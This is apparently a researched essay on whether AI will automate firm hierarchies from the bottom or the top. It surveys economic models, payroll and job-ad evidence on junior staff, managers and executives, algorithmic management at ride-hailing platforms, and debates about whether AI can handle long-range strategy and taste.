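Ide and Talamàs illustrate the model with a uniform distribution of knowledge across the population and *h* set at 0.5. Before AI, anyone who can solve more than about 76 percent of problems is a solver. Solving the model with these settings gives the incomes below, where 1 is the value of one solved problem.

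| Problems the person can solve | Before AI | Basic AI (solves 42.5%) | Advanced AI (solves 85%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 42.5% | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| 85% | 1.00 | 1.48 | 0.85 |
| All | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

People who know exactly as much as the AI always lose, because the cost of renting an AI agent sets the price of their knowledge. People at the top gain in both cases, while people at the bottom gain only if the AI is good enough to help them.

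The most knowledgeable person earns 2.00 with either AI. With *h* at 0.5, that person can answer two questions per period, and each answer solves a problem the AI failed to solve. Better AI fails less often, so the person supervises more agents and still answers two questions per period.

A person who can't solve everything is in a weaker position. What matters is the share of the AI's failures that the person can fix:

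*share fixed = (person's knowledge − AI's knowledge) / (1 − AI's knowledge)*

Someone who can solve 97 percent of problems can fix 95 percent of the basic AI's failures but only 80 percent of the advanced AI's. That share falls to zero as the AI catches up with that person. In this model, a human at the top is valuable only while they can solve problems the AI can't. Ide and Talamàs also considered AI that can solve every problem, and found that its arrival makes the most knowledgeable people worse off.

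In another extension, compute is so plentiful that the agents run out of work. Everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed, and the most knowledgeable people specialize in the problems it cannot solve. This version is closest to Branwen's picture.

### The same AI can start at the top or the bottom

The basic AI in the table solves 42.5 percent of problems. If it is autonomous, firms use it only as a worker. An AI that can only advise cannot be a worker, so firms use it as a solver for the least knowledgeable people. Automation then starts in the upper layer, even though the AI solves the same share of problems.

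A person who can solve nothing alone earns 0.43 with the advisory AI, compared with 0.27 if the same AI is autonomous. The advisory AI does not compete for production work, and its advice is free in the model because the spare compute has no other use. Some compute stays idle, so total output is lower than with autonomous AI. The most knowledgeable people prefer autonomous AI because it can do routine work for them.

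The order of automation depends on how capable and how autonomous AI is. If AI starts out autonomous but basic and then improves, it takes over workers' jobs first and some solvers' jobs later. If regulators or customers stop it from acting alone, it begins by replacing advice from senior staff. The order could also differ between countries, because AI that counts as basic where most people are highly knowledgeable may count as advanced elsewhere.

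The AI solvers in the model help the least knowledgeable workers, so top-automated firms would appear first where the work is simplest. This fits the suggestion that small firms without professional managers would be early users of automated managers. But an AI solver only answers questions and does not set budgets, dismiss people or choose products, so a top-automated firm need not have anything like an AI chief executive.

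### When people have to check the work

Ide and Talamàs assume that AI agents, like people, either solve a problem or ask for help. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) adds AI that gives plausible but wrong answers. In its model, the firm has human workers check all of the AI's work and redo whatever is wrong.

In one of their numerical examples, checking a task takes 40 percent as long as doing it, and redoing a failed one takes 80 percent as long. If AI does half the tasks and gets 10 percent of them wrong, work that used to take people 100 hours now takes them 50 hours for their own tasks, 20 for checking the AI's work and 4 for fixing its mistakes. Automating half the tasks therefore saves only 26 percent of the labour.

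The hardest problems still go to senior experts, so the firm needs about as many experts as before. If it had 20 workers per expert, it now has about 15. As the AI improves, it becomes more profitable to hire fewer but more knowledgeable workers, who pass fewer problems up. The number of workers per expert eventually rises, and if the AI is capable and reliable enough, the separate layer of experts disappears. Xu and colleagues found that the number of workers per expert fell and then rose whether AI automated or assisted people, and whether it did so at the worker or the expert level. A firm that dismissed its managers as soon as AI arrived could therefore have too few.

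The people in this model catch every error. If they missed some, the span of control would be misleading. For example, an AI that solves 90 percent of problems but notices only half of its failures passes 5 percent of problems to a manager instead of 10. With *h* at 0.25, a manager then appears able to support 80 agents rather than 40. The firm seems to need fewer managers, but 5 percent of its work contains undetected errors. How much that matters depends on the loss per error, as in the comparison of support tickets and market entry.

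### How far one person's attention can stretch

Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, asked how large a manager's team could grow if AI greatly reduced the time most coordination takes. He divided the time a manager spends on each worker into a routine part, which AI can shrink, and a remainder, which it can't. Managers spend the remainder on consequential choices whose alternatives they can't easily test first, such as an editor's decision to run a contested story.

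If each worker takes 5 percent of a manager's time, the manager can support 20 workers. Suppose 1 of those 5 percentage points goes to consequential choices and the other 4 to routine work. Cutting the routine part by 90 percent lets the manager support about 71 workers, and eliminating it raises the number to 100. Further progress in AI can raise it above 100 only if the consequential choices also take less time, for example because the firm can try several options in parallel.

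The limit applies only to decisions that multiply with the number of workers. A chief executive needs about as long to choose next year's product whether 100 or 10,000 agents will build it. One who makes a few decisions for the whole firm could in principle direct a pyramid of any size, but one who looks at "every individual thing", as Branwen imagined, would soon become the bottleneck. Farach did not measure the remainder in real firms. His model is about people managing people, and he cautioned that applying it to AI agents would need a separate test.

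The number of questions also depends on when agents choose to ask. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person, who can answer at most one question per period. An agent building a sales report might need to know which time zone defines a business day. It can look for the answer itself or ask, but asking may delay another agent that truly needs a person. An agent with more work to do while it waits may ask sooner, which adds to the queue. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that the number of agents a person can oversee before tiring or making too many errors varies with the goal and the field.

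*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is more optimistic about how much one person can oversee. It describes firms with a few highly expert people, in which a single "super-verifier" steers a large fleet of agents. But these firms also record how their experts judge the work. Those records make later checking cheaper and allow more automation, so the experts' advantage could shrink with each decision they make.

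Replacing those experts with younger people may be difficult too. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which novices gain skill only by working alongside experts, and give their labour in exchange for this training. If a firm gives the novices' work to machines, people can no longer learn to direct that work. Bottom-up automation could therefore preserve the human job at the top for a generation while leaving fewer people able to do it.

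### Cost pressure at each level

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) bases its model on cost instead of knowledge. A firm gives a task to AI when that is cheaper than using a person, after counting the risks of each. The paper assumes that the cost of human coordination rises through the hierarchy at least as fast as the cost of AI coordination. If nothing else differs between levels, replacing people then tends to save more nearer the top.

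That gives a cost-based case for automating from the top down, but it depends on that assumption and on AI being no riskier at the top than lower down. Banerjee and colleagues also identify conditions under which middle managers are the most exposed. Roughly, the incentive to replace people has to rise with rank while the feasibility of replacing them falls, so that both are high enough in the middle. They do not estimate how often real firms meet these conditions.

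### What the models leave out

In the knowledge-hierarchy models, a problem is either solved or not within a single period, and everyone can see the result. Nobody has to choose between a project that pays now and one that pays more later, so AI myopia, which is central to Branwen's argument, can't arise in these models.

These models also leave out vision. Problems arrive from outside the model, and the person at the top waits for the ones that others could not solve. Ide and Talamàs note that their model does not explain where production opportunities come from. Klahr and Leavitt described work moving down the hierarchy, with vague new tasks entering at the top and becoming better defined as they descend. Deciding that the firm should make phones instead of computers is different from solving a problem that a worker passed up. If most of a chief executive's value comes from such choices,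 these models could be right about every layer except the top one.

These models also leave out power. Firms put people and AI wherever they add most to output or cost least, and a solver whom AI can replace moves into routine work without resisting. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025) comes a little closer to office politics, though the employer who decides whom to replace is never a candidate for replacement. The employer can replace only one member of a team that works in sequence, and has to consider how hard the others will work when they can't tell whether AI has replaced a colleague.

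## Which layers of the firm has AI replaced so far?

In the models, AI that can work alone takes over workers' jobs before their managers' jobs. Employment records roughly fit that order. Firms have hired fewer junior staff for work that AI can do, though they have mostly kept the juniors they had. Some have cut middle managers, probably more to save money than because AI could do the job. There is no good evidence that AI has displaced executives. The main exception is ride-hailing and delivery, where software took over much of the supervisor's job years ago while people kept driving.

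### Junior staff

The most current figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time American workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by "exposure", an estimate of how much of the work a language model could do. They tracked employment by age in each group from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026.

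Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew 6 percent in the whole sample and 4 percent even in the most exposed group, so these firms show no sign of mass job losses.

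The gap comes from firms hiring fewer people. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave or lose their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones.

Age is only a rough guide to rank. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) measured rank more directly in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*. They used LinkedIn résumés from about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms, and the data company Revelio Labs assigned each job a seniority level. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. Only 10,433 firms had done so by March 2025, but they accounted for 16 percent of employment in the data.

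In the May 2026 version of the study, junior employment at adopters followed the same path as at other firms until the end of 2022, then fell about 9 percent behind within six quarters. Senior employment at adopters kept growing faster than elsewhere, as it had since 2015. Slower hiring again explained most of the junior decline. But "senior" covers everyone from associates to top executives, so the results don't show whether middle managers lost ground.

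### Interest rates, over-hiring and timing

Rising interest rates are the main rival explanation. American rates began rising in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Sabet, Simon and colleagues (2026) found that the gap in unemployment risk between occupations more and less exposed to AI narrows as interest rates rise. Once they controlled for rates, adding an AI effect after ChatGPT's launch explained almost none of the remaining variation. They concluded that the apparent penalty for exposed occupations came from rising rates. They acknowledged, though, that the central bank's main rate had been above 3 percent in only two months before the launch, so their data do not separate the two causes well.

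Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the same explanation by adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. They also adjusted for remote work, which may make firms less willing to train beginners, and for the share of workers with degrees. The table gives employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed group relative to the least exposed.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth |
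|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

Adjusting for interest rates makes no difference. The measure of interest-rate sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. But the gap kept widening after rates peaked and started to fall, which is hard to explain by rates alone.

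Education is a more serious problem. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the remaining 8 points are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Whether the adjustment is appropriate depends on why graduates' jobs are doing badly. AI could be the reason, because language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from courses and textbooks. In that case, the adjustment hides part of AI's effect. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, the adjustment correctly removes a separate cause.

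Over-hiring during the pandemic explains part of the decline. By mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations had risen about 13 points from its 2018 and 2019 level, relative to the least exposed occupations. This relative employment has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points reversed the earlier rise, and the other 17 took it below its 2018 and 2019 level. Excluding technology firms or computer occupations, where over-hiring was a common complaint, gives similar results.

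In Hosseini and Lichtinger's study, junior employment at adopters began to fall awkwardly early, in the first quarter of 2023. Before then, about 30 firms a month had posted their first advertisement for an AI role, for a total of roughly 500 of the eventual 10,433. Most of the "adopters" were therefore cutting back on juniors before they had visibly adopted AI.

Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over, because not hiring someone is cheaper than dismissing them later. They also compared firms by the date each first advertised for AI specialists. Junior employment began to fall about two quarters after that date and was 8 percent lower after eight quarters, with no significant difference beforehand. This is better evidence that adoption had an effect, although a firm that starts recruiting AI specialists may also be reorganizing in other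 ways. If expectations drove much of the early decline, some of it could reverse at firms that expected too much of AI.

The size of the effect outside these samples is uncertain. ADP's clients in the payroll study are mostly larger firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for 2022 to 2024. The gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in the survey, which could be due to chance. But in professional, information and financial services, the gaps were similar, at 23 and 21 points. AI has probably reduced junior hiring in office work, but 19 percent would be a poor estimate of its effect on young workers across the economy.

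### Middle managers

Firms that talk about removing managers are easier to find than data showing that AI replaced them. *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026) cites a Korn Ferry finding that about 41 percent of employees said their companies had trimmed management layers in the previous year. *Middle Management is Being Rewritten, Not Removed* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2025) cites a forecast by the research company Gartner that by 2026 one in five companies would use AI to eliminate more than half of their middle-management jobs. Middle managers were still a growing share of the American labour force when that article appeared in May 2025.

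If firms remove managers and keep everyone else, the remaining managers should have larger teams. Hanowell's *Are teams getting bigger?* looked for this in ADP records of more than 300,000 people at companies with at least 250 employees. Dozens of large employers had announced plans in late 2024 to cut management staff, but by May 2025 there was no clear sign that teams had recently grown. The average team had 7.4 people in January 2019, shrank during the pandemic and then recovered to about 97 percent of its earlier size.

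In the technology industry, where many of the announcements came from, the average team shrank from 6.6 people to 5.3. Hanowell suggests that large companies struggle to agree on which managers should go, especially when the middle managers at risk often help decide. The smaller teams are weak evidence that people in charge of cuts protect their own layer, but firms may instead have shed other staff and given the extra work to managers.

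A firm that stops hiring juniors but keeps its managers will end up with smaller teams. Xu and colleagues' model similarly predicted fewer workers per expert in the early stages of AI adoption. But technology teams began shrinking years before generative AI spread, so AI can't be the whole reason.

Small firms look very different. In *The Manager Mass Exodus*, Terrazas (2025) followed 8,500 businesses with 2 to 500 employees that used the payroll company Gusto from January 2019 to September 2024. The number of non-managers per manager rose from a little over three to nearly six, and the share of workers who managed anyone fell from almost 25 percent to about 15 percent. By late 2024, hiring was 40 percent below its January 2022 level for managers and 11 percent below for other staff.

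Firms do have fewer managers per worker, but the details don't suggest that AI is the cause. Terrazas links the sharper rise in workers per manager from early 2023 to inflation and interest rates, which made firms cut costs. The largest increases came in sectors such as transport, warehousing, education and health. In information and professional services, where language models can do far more of the work, the number of workers per manager rose by less than one in five years. If AI were replacing managers, those two sectors should have had the larger increases.

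Other measures give a mixed picture:

- According to Gallup, the average number of people reporting to a manager rose from 10.9 in 2024 to 12.1 in 2025. The increase since 2013 was nearly 50 percent, so most of it came before 2024.
- Becker's Hospital Review's *Big companies shrink manager, executive ranks* reports an analysis by Live Data Technologies in which American public companies had cut their middle managers by about 6 percent since the end of 2021.
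- Advertisements for middle managers were about 42 percent lower in late 2025 than at their peak in April 2022, according to Revelio Labs figures that Quartz cites. UC Today reports a fall of 12.3 percent from 2024 to 2025.

Vacancies have fallen much more than jobs. A company can leave a post empty for a year, or promote someone without advertising, so a 42 percent fall in advertisements doesn't mean that 42 percent of managers have gone. April 2022 was also an unusually busy time for hiring.

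Axios' *Middle managers fade as AI rises* (2025) describes a less direct way AI may be eliminating managers' jobs. It wasn't clear that AI was replacing managers' work, but companies needed to cut costs, particularly because they were spending so much on AI. When a manager loses a job for that reason, somebody else has to do the work. Revelio Labs found that the share of middle-management job ads asking for leadership skills had risen by 3.2 percentage points in a year, more than for junior or senior executive posts, and suggested that firms need more coordination as they adopt AI.

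The data in both payroll studies of managers end by May 2025, so they can't show what firms have done with more capable AI agents since then. *How is AI disrupting leadership roles?* (Tilo, 2026) covers a Conference Board survey from October 2026, in which 38 percent of 775 leaders expected AI adoption to mean fewer middle managers. Such expectations often exceed the cuts that follow. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares two rounds of a McKinsey survey. In the earlier round, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in the next, only 14 percent said it had.

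### Earlier AI and the shape of firms

An earlier generation of AI seems to have had almost the opposite effect on hierarchy. Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk, Alex He and James Hodson studied American firms that invested in AI during the 2010s, when that usually meant hiring specialists to build systems that made predictions from a company's data. As firms invested more, the share of junior workers rose, while the shares of middle managers and senior workers fell. Hosseini and Lichtinger note that these firms also grew faster in sales and employment, and that their workforces became more educated and technical.

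One explanation is that prediction systems gave junior staff answers they would once have needed from a manager. A loan officer who can see a reliable credit score has less reason to ask a superior. Such systems resemble the advisory AI in Ide and Talamàs's model, which replaces help from managers because it can't do the junior staff's work. Generative AI can write the first draft or the routine code itself, so it competes more directly with junior staff. The difference may also have arisen because firms building AI in the 2010s needed to recruit many young technical graduates. Either way, the earlier result is a reason not to assume that AI always reduces junior employment first.

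### Software as the supervisor

The main existing case of top-down automation is algorithmic management, in which software directs and evaluates people who do the physical work. It became common on ride-hailing and delivery platforms in the 2010s, well before companies had useful language models.

In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that a group of Uber drivers were workers rather than independent contractors, and its judgment described how Uber managed them. Uber set the fares. Its app offered drivers trips, tracked how many they accepted, and could temporarily log out those who turned down too many. Passengers rated each driver, and a driver with a low average could receive warnings and eventually lose access to the app. A taxi company would once have needed dispatchers and supervisors for most of this.

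| Supervisor's task | What the software does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning work | Matches trips to nearby drivers | Choose which cities and services to offer |
| Setting pay | Calculates the price of each trip | Set the pricing policy |
| Checking performance | Collects ratings and acceptance rates | Choose the measures and the limits |
| Discipline | Sends warnings and suspends access | Handle appeals and serious complaints |

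Warehouses have automated some of the same tasks. In a letter that The Verge published in 2019, a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's system tracked each worker's productivity and automatically generated warnings and dismissals for those who fell short. Amazon said supervisors could override the system. Supervisors also stayed on the warehouse floor to train people and deal with accidents, which an app can't do well.

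People can have formal control over a decision that software effectively makes, as can also happen in a boardroom. In 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam found that people had played little more than a symbolic part in Uber's decisions to close some drivers' accounts. A European Union directive now requires a human to decide whether to suspend or close a platform worker's account. It gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law.

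This is only partly top-down automation, because software took over the lowest layer of management while executives continued to decide where the company would operate, how much to spend on growth and when to leave a market. The platforms also did not have to dismiss many supervisors. They were new companies that built the software before recruiting drivers, so they had few managers with jobs to protect.

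Supervising drivers was also unusually easy to automate. A trip lasts minutes, the phone records the route, and the passenger gives a score at the end. The software can compare thousands of similar trips a day and test a new way of assigning them in one city before using it elsewhere. Supervising a team of engineers for a year provides no comparable measurements or chances to experiment. The platforms show that software can manage people before it can replace them, if their work is easy to measure.

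### Executives

The number of executives has fallen at some companies, but nobody has shown that AI was the cause. In the Live Data Technologies analysis, the number of senior executives at American public companies fell by nearly 5 percent, only slightly less than the drop in middle managers. These cuts began before generative AI was widely used, and companies often cut an executive post by merging two departments under one person.

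Job advertisements have fallen most for senior roles, but this doesn't establish that AI is replacing firms' staff from the top down. The Wealth Advisor reports Revelio Labs figures from a slowdown in white-collar hiring, when openings fell by 14 percent for entry-level roles, 43 percent for middle managers and 57 percent for senior leaders. Firms advertise few senior posts and can easily postpone creating new ones. If AI were taking over executives' work, there should also be firms whose executives left and whose decisions passed to software, but these figures contain no evidence of that.

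Only 4 percent of the leaders in the Conference Board survey expected cuts to top executive roles, compared with 36 percent who expected fewer front-line managers and project leaders. Leaders have an interest in believing their own roles are safe, and they also have a large say in whether those roles are cut.

Executives' own use of AI appears modest. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, and a quarter didn't use it at all. Average use was only 1.5 hours a week, or 3 percent of a 50-hour week. Time is an imperfect measure of AI's influence, since ten minutes with an AI could change a decision about an acquisition. Executives may also rely on analysis that junior staff produced with AI without counting this as their own use.

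### Low in the hierarchy, or easy to check?

Junior employment could have fallen because juniors have little power, or because firms can easily check their work. If the reason is juniors' lack of power, executives would probably keep their jobs longer.

The best evidence comes from job advertisements. Hosseini and Lichtinger matched 355,013 advertisements from 1,000 firms to a standard list of tasks. After ChatGPT's launch, firms that adopted AI removed AI-exposed tasks from junior advertisements more than other firms did. They did not do the same for senior advertisements, even within the same occupation at the same firm. The junior result is only marginally significant on its own. Still, if AI took over a task wherever it appeared, the task should have disappeared from senior jobs too.

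That seems to favour rank, but a task can keep its name while the work changes. A junior programmer who "writes code" may produce routine functions that someone else reviews, while a senior one may now spend the day deciding whether the AI's version is safe to use. In a related finding, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Anthropic's model Claude. For workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in occupations where people mostly use Claude to help with their own work. Unwritten knowledge gained from experience, rather than rank, may protect these older workers.

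Juniors are also more vulnerable to any slowdown in hiring. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's data, they made up 55 percent of staff but 67 percent of new hires at the average firm, so a hiring freeze would reduce their numbers first even if AI had nothing to do with it. A slowdown can't explain everything, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI, both among jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

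Neither study measures how easy work is to check, which differs from exposure. Receptionists, for example, rank fairly high on exposure, although part of their work is hard to check. A better test would compare junior jobs whose results are hard to check with senior jobs whose results are easy to check, at firms using the same AI. Ride-hailing comes closest to this comparison, and there software took over the supervisor's work before the driver's.

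## Why might long-range strategic judgement stay human?

Uber's software could judge a driver's work within minutes, but a chief executive who takes a firm into a new business may wait ten years to learn whether the decision was right. People might keep an edge in such decisions because AI has few finished ten-year projects to learn from, depends on past data, or lacks taste. A human leader's conviction might also get more out of employees, even if AI made better decisions.

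### Too few finished projects

Branwen based his claim about myopia on reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial and error. The system takes actions in some environment, such as moves in a chess game, and receives a reward when it does well, such as a point for winning. Training makes the actions that led to rewards more likely. One complete attempt, such as one game, is an episode. Developers often make later rewards count for less by multiplying each one by a discount factor, a number slightly below 1, for every step of delay. If each step is a month:

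*weight of a payoff after t months = (discount factor)ᵗ*

| Monthly discount factor | Weight after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 54% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 0.99 | 89% | 55% | 30% |
| 1 (no discounting) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a monthly discount factor of 0.95, an AI would take $1 million today over $3 million in five years, because it values the later sum at about $140,000. With a factor of 0.99, it values the later sum at $1.6 million and waits. A factor of 0.99 equals an annual discount rate of about 13 percent, close to the return that many firms demand of new investments. Developers can also choose any factor, so discounting gives people no lasting advantage.

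The shortage of long episodes is harder to fix. Even with no discounting, an AI needs many finished attempts to learn from, and a ten-year strategy produces one result a decade. That result is also the only evidence for judging hundreds of separate decisions. Developers could split the project into one-year episodes, but this brings the myopia back. If the reward is the profit at the end of December, the AI will learn to cancel research that would have raised profits in year four, because nothing after December affects its score.

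In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with one of the founders of reinforcement learning, Patel raised the case of a start-up that pays out once in ten years. Sutton replied that the field already has a method for this, the value function, a running estimate of how things will turn out. When a chess program captures a piece, its estimated chance of winning goes up, and that increase rewards the capture immediately. Similarly, signing a first large customer might raise a start-up's estimated chance of being sold for $1 billion from 2 to 3 percent. That adds $10 million to the expected payoff, and the AI can learn from the increase on the day of the signing.

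This can make an AI very patient. Sutton mentioned AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and will sacrifice pieces for a position that pays off only much later. But AlphaZero could check its estimates against millions of finished games. A business AI would have to base its estimates mostly on whatever accompanied success in the past. If it overrates press coverage or user numbers, it will pursue those. It could then plan ten years ahead and still make the "justifiable" choices that Branwen described.

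Chief executives have the same problem, though. Someone who runs companies for thirty years sees at most three ten-year strategies through. Most of what they know about strategy comes from shorter projects and other people's experience, and AI can learn from those too. Sutton pointed out that a digital system could learn something once and copy it, while every child has to learn about the world from the beginning. If one system ran 5,000 firms, it could pool 5,000 ten-year results after a decade. Those results would not be independent, since one recession, or one mistake that every copy makes, could affect thousands of firms at once.

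Simulation would give results much sooner, but an AI trained on simulated customers would also learn any mistakes in how the simulation models their behaviour.

If people have an edge here, it probably comes from drawing better lessons from a few cases. Sutton thought current AI was bad at this. In his view, nothing in the standard training method makes a system generalize well to new situations, and when one does, it is because researchers kept adjusting it until it did. Patel disagreed, giving the example of coding agents, which had become better at choosing designs that developers like, even where many designs would work. If that improvement carries over from code to business, the shortage of ten-year results matters much less.

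### Going beyond the data

More finished projects wouldn't help much if AI could only repeat what had worked before. Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argued that AI is backward-looking because it learns statistical patterns from existing data, while strategy needs forward-looking causal theory. By this they mean an account of why something untried would work, which people can also use to decide what to try.

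Felin and Holweg's main illustration is a language model trained in 1633 on everything people had written up to then and asked about Galileo's view that the earth goes around the sun. Most of the texts, from Aristotle and Ptolemy to the popular astronomy textbooks, put the earth at the centre, and Ptolemy's system predicted the planets' motions very well. Copernicus's work would be a small and mostly banned exception. They conclude that the model's answer would describe Galileo's view as delusional. Its answers would be more likely to support the astrology of the eminent astronomer Tycho Brahe, and the model could not distinguish which of the two unsupported beliefs was true.

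Felin and Holweg use powered flight to show what people can do instead. In 1888, the scientist Joseph LeConte concluded that human flight was impossible because no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds. In 1903, after another inventor failed very publicly, the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew nine weeks later. They had divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, so they knew which experiments to run, and those experiments gave them data that nobody else had. Felin and Holweg call a belief that goes beyond the evidence a "data-belief asymmetry", which is close to what vision means here.

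The examples are less convincing as a comparison between people and AI. Felin and Holweg admit that they picked a case where the belief turned out to be right. Most astronomers in 1633 would also have failed the Galileo test, and a typical chief executive is more like them than like Galileo. The thought experiment also assumes that a model repeats the most common view. But a model predicts words from their context, so one trained on Copernicus could probably set out his case if asked. It might lack a reason to prefer that case to Ptolemy's. Newer training methods reward correct answers, which provides a reason wherever someone can check the answer.

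Felin and Holweg also wrote that language models can't reason or create new knowledge, although they limited this to the AI of the time. AI has since proved new theorems, so their broad claim is wrong, but their narrower claim about strategy could still be right. When Patel brought up AI's success at mathematics, Sutton answered that proving a theorem means working out what follows from assumptions, while the consequences of acting in the world have to be learned from experience.

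Felin repeated the argument in a 2026 debate among seven scholars, published by Csaszar and colleagues. He pointed out that researchers in Zurich have built something like the 1633 model, by training models only on books and newspapers published before cutoff dates ranging from 1913 to 1946. He says these models merely summarize the dominant beliefs of their day, but he reports no test of this. A fair test might be to give a model trained on nothing later than 1913 a set of business proposals from that year and compare its choices with those of investors at the time.

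Felin has better evidence from venture capital. According to his summary, a study by Bonelli found that investors who adopted machine learning and similar tools put more money into start-ups that resembled past successes. They became better at predicting ordinary outcomes but less likely to back the unusual companies that turned into rare, very large successes. Those tools made predictions from past deals, so the result may not apply to a model that can read and assess a founder's argument. Still, the pattern is what Felin's theory predicts, and it comes from real investment decisions.

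Csaszar replied in the debate that people, too, have only the past to learn from. He thought AI could get beyond existing ideas without imitating human insight. It could search millions of combinations of business models and markets, far more than a management team could consider. Developers could also have one AI propose a plan, another attack it, a third play the competitors and a fourth play the customers, and repeat this until the plan improves. Karim Lakhani, another participant, added that most innovation recombines existing knowledge. Even the Wright brothers built on thirty years of earlier research.

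Felin objected that recombination doesn't explain how anyone finds the few useful combinations among a vast number of useless ones. Csaszar's model for how to find them is a chess program, which combines a rough evaluation of each position with an enormous search. But the more combinations a program searches, the more bad ones its evaluator will wrongly approve. Suppose ten combinations in a million would be great successes. An evaluator that recognizes all ten, and wrongly approves only one in a thousand of the others, would approve about 1,010 combinations, and 99 percent of them would be bad. A chess program can soon find out which moves were bad by playing on, but a firm would have to launch the products to find out.

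Csaszar accepts that this is the main obstacle. He says AI can do strategy only "if we make strategy verifiable", and he proposes three kinds of tests:

- Prediction tasks with known answers, such as how share prices reacted to an announcement or how a product launch went.
- Comparisons in which experts rate plans by AI and by people for novelty, feasibility and expected value.
- Tests of the qualities a board would want in a chief executive, such as knowledge of the business, attitude to risk and causal reasoning.

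These tests would help, but two of them rely on people's current opinions. Investors who had just read about the failed flight in 1903 would probably have marked down the shares of any company that announced an aeroplane. An AI that predicted their reaction perfectly would have learned to avoid one of the decade's best opportunities. The outcomes of product launches are a better standard, though they take longer to measure. Until such tests exist, Csaszar himself would keep people in charge of decisions with high stakes and weak feedback, which make up much of a chief executive's work.

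### Taste and the justifiable choice

Somebody has to choose among those 1,010 candidates, and Branwen expected this to be the job of a person with taste. His word "justifiable" suggests why AI might be bad at it. When developers have no results to train on, they can have people or another AI grade the proposals by written criteria, such as evidence of demand, fit with the firm's skills and time to pay back the investment. A cheaper version of the firm's best-selling product can do well on all three, while a product that nobody has asked for yet has no evidence of demand. Training on such grades would probably teach AI to propose the cheaper version and argue for it very well.

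Averaging the opinions of several judges has a similar effect. Suppose four judges each give the cheaper product 7 out of 10 and give the strange one 10, 10, 3 and 3. The cheaper product wins with an average of 7 to 6.5. In the debate published by Csaszar and colleagues, Felin cited a study by Gius of start-up competitions, which found that disagreement among the judges predicted success. If that is generally true, averaging discards some of the most useful information.

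This is only partly a weakness of AI, because people who have to justify their choices behave similarly. A hired chief executive has to convince a board, and a product manager a committee. Usually only a founder with enough votes to ignore objections can act on taste alone. Owners could give an AI the same freedom if they trusted it. Once someone has shown that disagreement predicts success, a developer can also add disagreement to the criteria.

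It may also be possible to learn taste from a record of someone's choices. A standard method gives every option a score and adjusts the scores until they fit the choices that the person made:

*chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))*

If A and B have equal scores, the chance that A is chosen is 50 percent, and if A leads by 2 points, it is 88 percent. A chief executive who picks the best of five proposals three times a week makes about 150 choices a year. Each choice shows that the winner beat four others, which gives 600 comparisons. That might be enough to predict what the person thinks of packaging or advertisements, but only one or two of the 150 choices might concern a new line of business. The model would also learn the person's mistakes, because the record doesn't show whether the winning proposal deserved to win.

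Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, wrote in the debate that a firm may have enough past results to train a model for routine decisions such as marketing campaigns. For big decisions that depend on innovation, she said, it isn't clear what the correct answers to train on would look like.

Branwen's example makes taste look safer from AI than it is in business. He imagined picking the essay he liked from several written by AIs, and he is the final authority on what he likes. A firm's products have to please its customers, so a chief executive's taste helps the firm only if it predicts what customers will want, and AI could turn out to be better at that. Branwen also seems to think AI can learn some of a person's taste, since he describes writing as a way to preserve one's preferences and influence future models.

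A person with excellent taste can use it only if the AIs present real alternatives. James Evans, a sociologist in the debate, noted that commercial AI systems tend to narrow many possibilities to one polished recommendation. In experiments by his group, people who received a single credible recommendation mostly accepted it, felt confident and were poor at telling true information from false. They did better when two AIs with opposite biases argued in front of them. A pyramid that sent its chief executive one well-argued proposal at a time would therefore waste much of the taste it was meant to rely on.

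### Vision as commitment

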